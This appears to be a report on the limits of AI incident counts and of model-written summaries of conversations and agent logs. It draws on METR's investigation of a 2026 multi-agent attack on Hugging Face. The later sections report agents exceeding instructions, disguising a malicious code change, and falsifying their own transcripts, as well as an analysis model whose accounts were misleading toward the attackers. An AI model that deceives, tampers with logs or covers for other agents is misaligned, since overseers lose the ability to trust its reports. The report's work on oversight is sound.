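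Even good test results can be misleading if real incidents are rare in the news. In the OECD's test, 245 of the 339 examples were real incidents, but in practice its software sorts through about 1,000 AI events a day and keeps perhaps 30. If exactly 30 of 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, a classifier that finds 90 per cent of them will find 27. If it also wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other 970, it will add 19 false ones, and about four in ten entries on the chart will be mistakes. The real error rate is unknown, but ordinary news should be easier to reject than the irrelevant examples in the OECD's test, which were deliberately chosen to resemble incidents.

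MIT's statements about its classifier are hard to reconcile. On the page with the yearly chart, MIT says that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. On the tracker's main page, it says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. One of the pages may be out of date. Outsiders cannot check the claim about agreement until the article appears. They would also need to know how often the experts agreed, because matching experts who often disagree about how to classify an incident would be weak evidence that the classifier is accurate.

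After informal spot-checks in 2025, Mylius estimated that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for around 20 per cent of incidents. These differences matter most when a viewer sets a severity threshold. Suppose 50 incidents belong at or above the threshold and 200 belong one point below it. If the model puts a tenth of each group on the wrong side, the chart shows 65 severe incidents instead of 50. The count rises because the group below the threshold is larger, so more incidents are wrongly added (20) than wrongly left out (5).

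Severity ratings also appear to put different kinds of harm on a single scale. The 2025 version rated ten kinds, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, and the current one rates thirteen. Mylius explains that the levels are meant for comparing harms of the same kind, and that a 4 for one kind is not equivalent to a 4 for another. Yet one of the ready-made views on MIT's site stacks incidents by their highest rating for any kind of harm, so deaths and privacy breaches can share a coloured segment. An official who wants to know which incidents were worst should select one kind of harm at a time.

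### A tenfold rise in the headlines

In early 2026 the financial blog Zero Hedge wrote about a chart of the OECD's monthly figures. Its summary, reproduced in Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, reports that content-related incidents rose from about 50 a month in early 2020 to nearly 500 in January 2026. The headline calls the increase "A Growing Threat".

The rise in reports may be real, but the headline presents it as a rise in danger. People used AI to produce text and images far more in 2026 than in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. If that use grew more than tenfold, as seems very likely, and the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same, the harm per use fell. The chance of being reported probably rose, though, because journalists now pay much more attention to AI. The OECD also changed its method during the period. Total harm may still have grown, which would be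 a good reason for concern, but the count alone is not enough to show by how much.

Booth is more careful, writing that reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and adding Atherton's explanation that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Business Standard (2026) quotes Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI expert, as saying that the OECD's figures spike before elections. This may be because campaigns produce more deepfakes or because reporters look harder for them, and the chart would look the same in either case.

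Labelling a chart's axis "Incidents reported in the news" rather than "AI incidents" can help a little. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) states the main limitation in its title, and it tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes rather than harm.

### Rates for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the main exception to the denominator problem. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision, and the state publishes how many miles the cars drive by themselves. The law keeps the chance that a collision is reported high and fairly stable, so dividing collisions by miles gives something close to a true rate. If a company has 10 collisions in one million miles and then 15 in three million, its collisions have risen by half while its rate has fallen from 10 per million miles to 5.

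Abraham and colleagues used these records to find out how much could be learned from news reports alone. The AI Incident Database contained 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57 per cent of the months. The team corrected the counts for delays and miles driven, then used a statistical model to look for periods of high and low risk. They concluded that this kind of model was inadequate for judging risk without human experts. The finding carries some weight because the co-authors include people from MIT's tracker and the AI Incident Database, who have an interest in the counts being useful.

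### Phases chosen by experts

The team's alternative comes from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case numbers, and they often did so by deciding which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
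| Rare occurrence | Isolated incidents, very few relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is high and steady |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are few and mild |

A panel of specialists chooses the phase after looking at the incident data, estimates of use and statistical model results. Each phase suggests a different response, from early monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. For an official, the label "endemic and unmitigated" is probably more useful than a chart bar showing 300 incidents, because the label includes a judgement about use and whether controls are working.

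The judgement can be wrong, and Abraham and colleagues accept that different analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. Their evidence is also much weaker for deepfakes than for cars. To estimate how widely people use deepfake tools, they counted the stars that programmers had given to eight popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Stars measure programmers' interest, so the count excludes fraudsters who pay for a ready-made service.

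Journalists may also overstate what a panel or an editor declares. The AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that, four days later, the *Guardian* reported the claim under a headline that called the post a study. A display of phases should therefore name the panel, give the date and explain the evidence for each phase.

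### Trends in harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that compares two periods. The analyst first writes a precise question with four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what time. She then estimates the trend in exposure (how often the harm could occur) and the trend in harm per exposure. The two trends together give one of four labels:

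- Escalating: harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is not falling.
- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is not.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is not.
- Receding: harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is not rising.

The invented chatbot would count as mitigating, since its use doubled and its harm rate halved, but a chart of reports would have made it look as if it was escalating.

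If the evidence is too weak, the label is "unclassifiable". The analyst expresses her uncertainty as a factor. With a factor of 3, an estimate of 1,000 harms has a 95 per cent range of about 333 to 3,000, and an estimate of 2,000 for the following year has a range of about 667 to 6,000. These ranges overlap so much that the apparent doubling is weak evidence of a real increase. A computer draws many random values from the ranges and calculates how often each label results, so a display can show "escalating: 55 per cent" instead of a label that looks certain.

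Their main example is the number of conversations a year in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had sought support. A language model found 2 matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some of the 2025 records summarised many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and three described safety tests. The model's estimate of the number of harms was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, at least a 5,000-fold rise. Neither figure is a believable measure of the trend. OpenAI's statement revealed thousands of cases at once, many of which would have gone unrecorded in a year without such a statement.

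### Natural frequencies, icon arrays and marked breaks

Few people have a feeling for the difference between 0.001 and 0.0005. When a rate is known, a natural frequency can express it as a number of cases out of a round total. For the invented chatbot, the first year would read, "Of every 10,000 uses, 10 caused harm, and one of those 10 was reported." The second year would read, "Of every 10,000 uses, 5 caused harm, and one of those 5 was reported." This wording makes it much easier to see why reports per use stayed the same while the chatbot became safer. Both sentences should use the same total, because readers may mistake "1 in 2,000" for a bigger risk than "1 in 1,000".

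An icon array draws these numbers as a grid with one square for each use. In the first year, 10 of 10,000 squares would be coloured, and one of those 10 would have a thick outline. In the second, 5 would be coloured and one of those outlined. The mostly uncoloured grid shows how rare the harm is. A bar chart of incidents cannot show this because it leaves out the uses that went well.

The experiment with bus passengers and countable dots only weakly supports using grids to explain rare harms to officials. A fair test would show some officials a bar chart of reports and others a pair of grids, then ask both groups whether the chatbot had become more or less dangerous. Neither tracker describes such a test of its own charts.

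For most kinds of AI harm, nobody could draw an accurate grid, because the number of uses is unknown. An agency can still easily improve a bar chart of reports by adding a vertical line wherever the method, the definition or the law changes, and a short note on what changed. The OECD's chart needs a line at November 2024, and charts that include reports to US authorities may need one at January 2027, when New York's reporting duty begins. Bars for recent months should be paler, with a note that more reports will arrive.

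### What a count can still establish

The best defence of the trackers is that a record of harm is useful even without a rate. Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded harms a hard lower bound, since the true number cannot be smaller than the number recorded. One well-documented case is enough to refute a ministry's claim that AI has never led to a wrongful arrest in its country. Atherton told Booth that reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience, so the true number is probably far above the lower bound.

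The argument works only if every record describes a separate harm that happened. The OECD's total includes hazards and probably some duplicates, and the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so neither total meets this condition. An official who wants a defensible minimum needs to filter for the harm in question, read the records, and remove duplicates, tests and unproven claims. For a narrow question, this may take only an afternoon.

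Records can also reveal kinds of harm that nobody was looking for. Reports of people whose delusions a chatbot seemed to reinforce showed that the problem existed long before anyone could estimate how common it was. Richards and colleagues also see a use for records of what happens after an incident. Since the database began recording public responses from the companies involved, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one. The editors may have missed some responses, but an official can use the list to find companies that still have questions to answer.

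## Summaries of conversations and agent logs written by language models

An incident tracker may count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as one event. An overseer deciding how to respond needs details such as whether the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions and whether they hid anything from people. The evidence is in their logs, which record what each agent did and, in this case, its reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and many of their individual logs are longer than a shelf of books.

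Oversight staff don't have time to read every conversation and agent log, so language models summarise them. A summary is easier to read than a chart, but readers can't tell from it what the model skipped.

### How METR read the records of the attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries because the agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent and often many millions of tokens (roughly, words) long. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, the three investigators, reading ten hours a day, would have finished fewer than four in six days.

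The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. For each stretch of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many messages themselves, but mostly saw only the parts of the transcripts that an agent had picked out.

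The published report is therefore a summary, written by people, of summaries written by models, and OpenAI removed some details from it. Even the widely quoted figure of about 700 attacking agents comes from one of the twelve searches.

METR acknowledges several limits of this method. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to use much of the analysis from three of the searches. They expect some errors remain. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading, so its anecdotes may be too charitable. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents also ran on Sol, and METR cannot rule out that the model lied in its analysis, though the investigators did not notice it doing so. The logs were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts.

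### Clio's route from conversations to clusters

METR put its method together in a hurry for one incident. Anthropic had already built a more general system, Clio, to study how people use its chatbot Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model notes several features of each conversation, such as its language, and sums up the user's request in a sentence.
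2. Software turns each sentence into an embedding, as the AI Incident Database does with news reports, and groups similar ones by a method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The computer starts with *k* centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
3. A model reads a sample of the sentences in each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short description.
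4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, for example 1,000 small clusters under 100 larger ones under 10 broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by any of the features from the first step.

Each level of summary loses detail. In one example from a public data set, a player of the online game Roblox asked why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put the question in a cluster about competitive gaming strategies and, at the top level, under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". Every label is defensible, but a reader could not guess the question from the top-level label.

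K-means also puts every conversation in some cluster, even those that resemble no others. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can group rare topics badly. The method is cheap, though, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

To protect privacy, Clio's models leave out personal details, and the software deletes clusters with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic's safety staff switch off this deletion when they look for abuse, and can trace results to individual accounts. An outside overseer who receives the privacy-protected version therefore sees less than the company does and misses the small clusters, where a new kind of harm would probably first appear.

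### Clio's accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues had people check each step, then tested the whole process on artificial conversations whose topics they knew:

| What they tested | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries of single conversations (100 of each kind) | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate cluster titles | 99% | 96% |
| Accurate titles at the higher level | 95% | 99% |
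| Artificial conversations sorted under the right broad topic (about 19,500 of each kind) | 94% | 84% |

In the first three rows, "concerning" means that Anthropic's safety software had flagged the conversation or cluster. On average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These are good results, although 93 correct summaries out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 86 to 97 per cent. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, usually the less harmful ones. Inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were mostly too vague about the type of harm. The lowest score, 84 per cent, was for the topics that matter most to oversight, though the researchers think that poor artificial conversations and overlapping categories explain part of the gap.

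The percentages are averages over many conversations, so readers can learn little from them about rare ones. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Their tests measured how well Clio sorts conversations, but not whether people who read its map draw the right conclusions.

### Searching logs with Docent and Inspect Scout

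Clio finds patterns without the user specifying what to look for. More recent tools can also search for a particular behaviour. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research organisation Transluce that finds problems in agent logs, such as faulty test tasks and unexpected behaviour. The user writes a rubric, a set of rules for what counts as the behaviour. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a model applies the rubric to each transcript separately, and a later step clusters the results. A user could, for example, find every attempt to open a missing file and then group the attempts by cause.

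Searching before clustering helps with rare events, which could otherwise be lost among thousands of ordinary cases in a cluster. The results can include citations, which appear as clickable links to the transcript, according to Transluce's *Search and clustering*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Meridian Labs on a similar tool, Inspect Scout. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that logs are worth reading because average pass rates can hide important differences in how agents behave. In the United States, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

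Inspect Scout runs "scanners", which AISI defines as functions that turn part of a transcript into a result. A scanner can be as simple as a yes-or-no question to a model, such as whether an agent appeared to solve its task in a way the user did not intend. Other scanners look for fixed patterns of text. Users can run scanners on thousands of transcripts at once and browse the results in a viewer.

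Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* also lists a function that checks a scanner against examples people have labelled. An overseer should ask for the results of this check and the exact question given to the scanner, because the wording can greatly change the answer. When METR searched for agents with an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, a narrow reading of the question gave at least 20 per cent, while earlier estimates with looser criteria had given about 50 per cent.

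### How three serious cases can vanish

Suppose a city's housing chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month. In three of them, a tenant facing eviction mentions wanting to die, and the chatbot only explains the deadline for an appeal. The director of the housing office receives a summary from a system like Clio. The cases could disappear as follows:

| Step | What the system does | Error |
|---|---|---|
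| Summarise each conversation | Writes "Tenant asks about the deadline for an appeal" for two of the three, and mentions distress in the third | Missed rare event |
| Cluster | Puts all three with 1,237 ordinary questions about appeals | Mixed cluster |
| Write a title | Reads 50 of the 1,240 sentences and writes "Explain eviction appeals" | Confident label |
| Write a description | Writes "Tenants received clear answers", without adding that this rests on a sample of 50 | Dropped qualification |
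| Build the hierarchy | Puts the cluster under "Routine housing questions" | Harmless heading |

The model that writes the title sees 50 of the 1,240 sentences, so it has a 4 per cent chance of seeing the one about distress. If all three sentences had mentioned distress, the chance of seeing at least one would still be about 12 per cent. Even a model that read all 1,240 sentences might reasonably choose a title that fits the other 1,237.

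Better clustering would not necessarily help, because even if the system recognised the three conversations as a separate group, a minimum group size of 50, set to protect privacy, would exclude them. Yet the system scores 99.98 per cent on the usual measure, the share of summaries that are accurate, if the only faulty ones are the two that omit the tenants' distress.

A direct search would work much better here, provided someone thought of what to search for. Suppose a model checks every conversation for whether the user expresses a wish to die, catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 103 conversations, which one person could read in an afternoon. It would have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three cases and a 73 per cent chance of catching all three.

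The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified entries in the transcripts. The investigators found them in follow-up work and wrote a search specifically for tampering. The new search identified the 96 transcripts but still missed several cases, including falsified entries by the agent that had founded the message board.

Searches for rare behaviour can also produce false alarms. METR searched for agents that had considered warning people about what was going on, and the investigators judged only three to six of the ten hits to be real.

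### Omission and overgeneralisation in model-written text

Models can also change the meaning of what they keep. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for broadened conclusions, such as "the treatment helped these patients" becoming "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in human-written ones.

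Those models are now old, and a scientific article is very different from an agent's log. However, newer models in the study tended to do worse than earlier ones, so progress alone may not have solved the problem.

The Hugging Face investigation provides more recent but anecdotal evidence. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. Sol did not make clear in its account that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls the account substantially misleading. Another analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time.

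People drop qualifications too. METR states in one heading that agents "did not attempt to notify humans", but the text below it reports only that a search by a model found no such attempt. The heading may well be true, but an official who reads only the headings will be more certain of it than the evidence allows.

### Reading everything badly or a little well

Without these summaries, nearly all the logs would usually go unread. METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Summaries can also reveal patterns that no single log contains. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have passed over them all. Staff investigated the cluster and found that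 the accounts were being used together to produce spam.

The main objection to these summaries is that readers cannot see what was left out. A table can mark a missing test with an empty cell, and a careful reader can spot a truncated axis on a chart, but nothing in a paragraph marks a missing sentence. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen logs knows she has not read the rest, and can calculate how far her findings are likely to be off. The director who reads "Tenants received clear answers" gets no warning that anything was omitted. METR also says that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its analysis agents made.

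A summary can be good evidence that something happened, because a person can open the log and confirm it, but it is poor evidence that something did not happen. An investigator looking for leads can therefore rely on summaries much more than an official who must certify that a chatbot has harmed nobody. Anthropic treats clusters from its Clio tool as leads, and takes no automatic action against users based on clusters alone.

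### Links, samples, counts and second summaries

Linking each claim to the passage behind it lets readers catch invented or distorted statements, but not omissions, which have no link to follow. The links also only help if readers click them, and few do on the open web. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, found that people clicked on a link in the AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with such a summary.

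Both studies observed ordinary browsing. Officials with a decision to make have more reason to check the sources, but an agency would be unwise to assume that they will do so unprompted. It could show the key passage beside each claim, or require whoever signs off a summary to open a few randomly chosen links.

A passage can also mislead without its context. METR's investigators, for example, found messages from the board hard to interpret in isolation. Outsiders may not have access to the context. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for the originals.

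Random samples can expose gaps that links don't reveal. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action and probably found the author of six more.

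But random samples can easily miss rare harms. If the housing director reads 100 of the 10,000 conversations at random, she has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of the three serious cases. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to read about 6,300. If she reads 300 and finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 100 of the month's conversations were serious cases. A summary should therefore come with the sample size and the highest rate of harm that the sample could have missed.

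A count of unclassified items shows how much of the record the categories failed to cover, but only when compared with the right total. METR's software could not classify 81,751 of the 1,200,597 entries on the message board, or about 7 per cent. But 1,048,169 of the entries were pieces of files, and the unclassified entries made up 54 per cent of the remaining 152,428. When the investigators looked at the unclassified entries, most seemed to be further pieces of files, with perhaps a few thousand messages among them. They left those entries unclassified rather than use less reliable rules to force them into categories. They also merged two categories of activity that their classifier could not reliably tell apart, which makes the chart less detailed but more trustworthy.

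K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the count of unclassified items would always be zero. A designer could instead set aside conversations that are far from every cluster centre and show how many there are. This would still miss the two tenants whose summaries never mentioned their distress, because their conversations would look like typical questions about appeals.

A second summary helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two models that each miss 20 per cent of serious cases will both miss only 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if they miss the same cases. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the misleading account of the malicious change. The second agent replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. Both analysis agents ran on the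 same model, and both apparently accepted the attackers' point of view.

An agency that wants an independent second summary should use another developer's model, give it different instructions and not show it the first summary. Staff can then read the original logs wherever the two summaries disagree. They should also read a few where the summaries agree, because summaries from different companies' models may still omit the same things.
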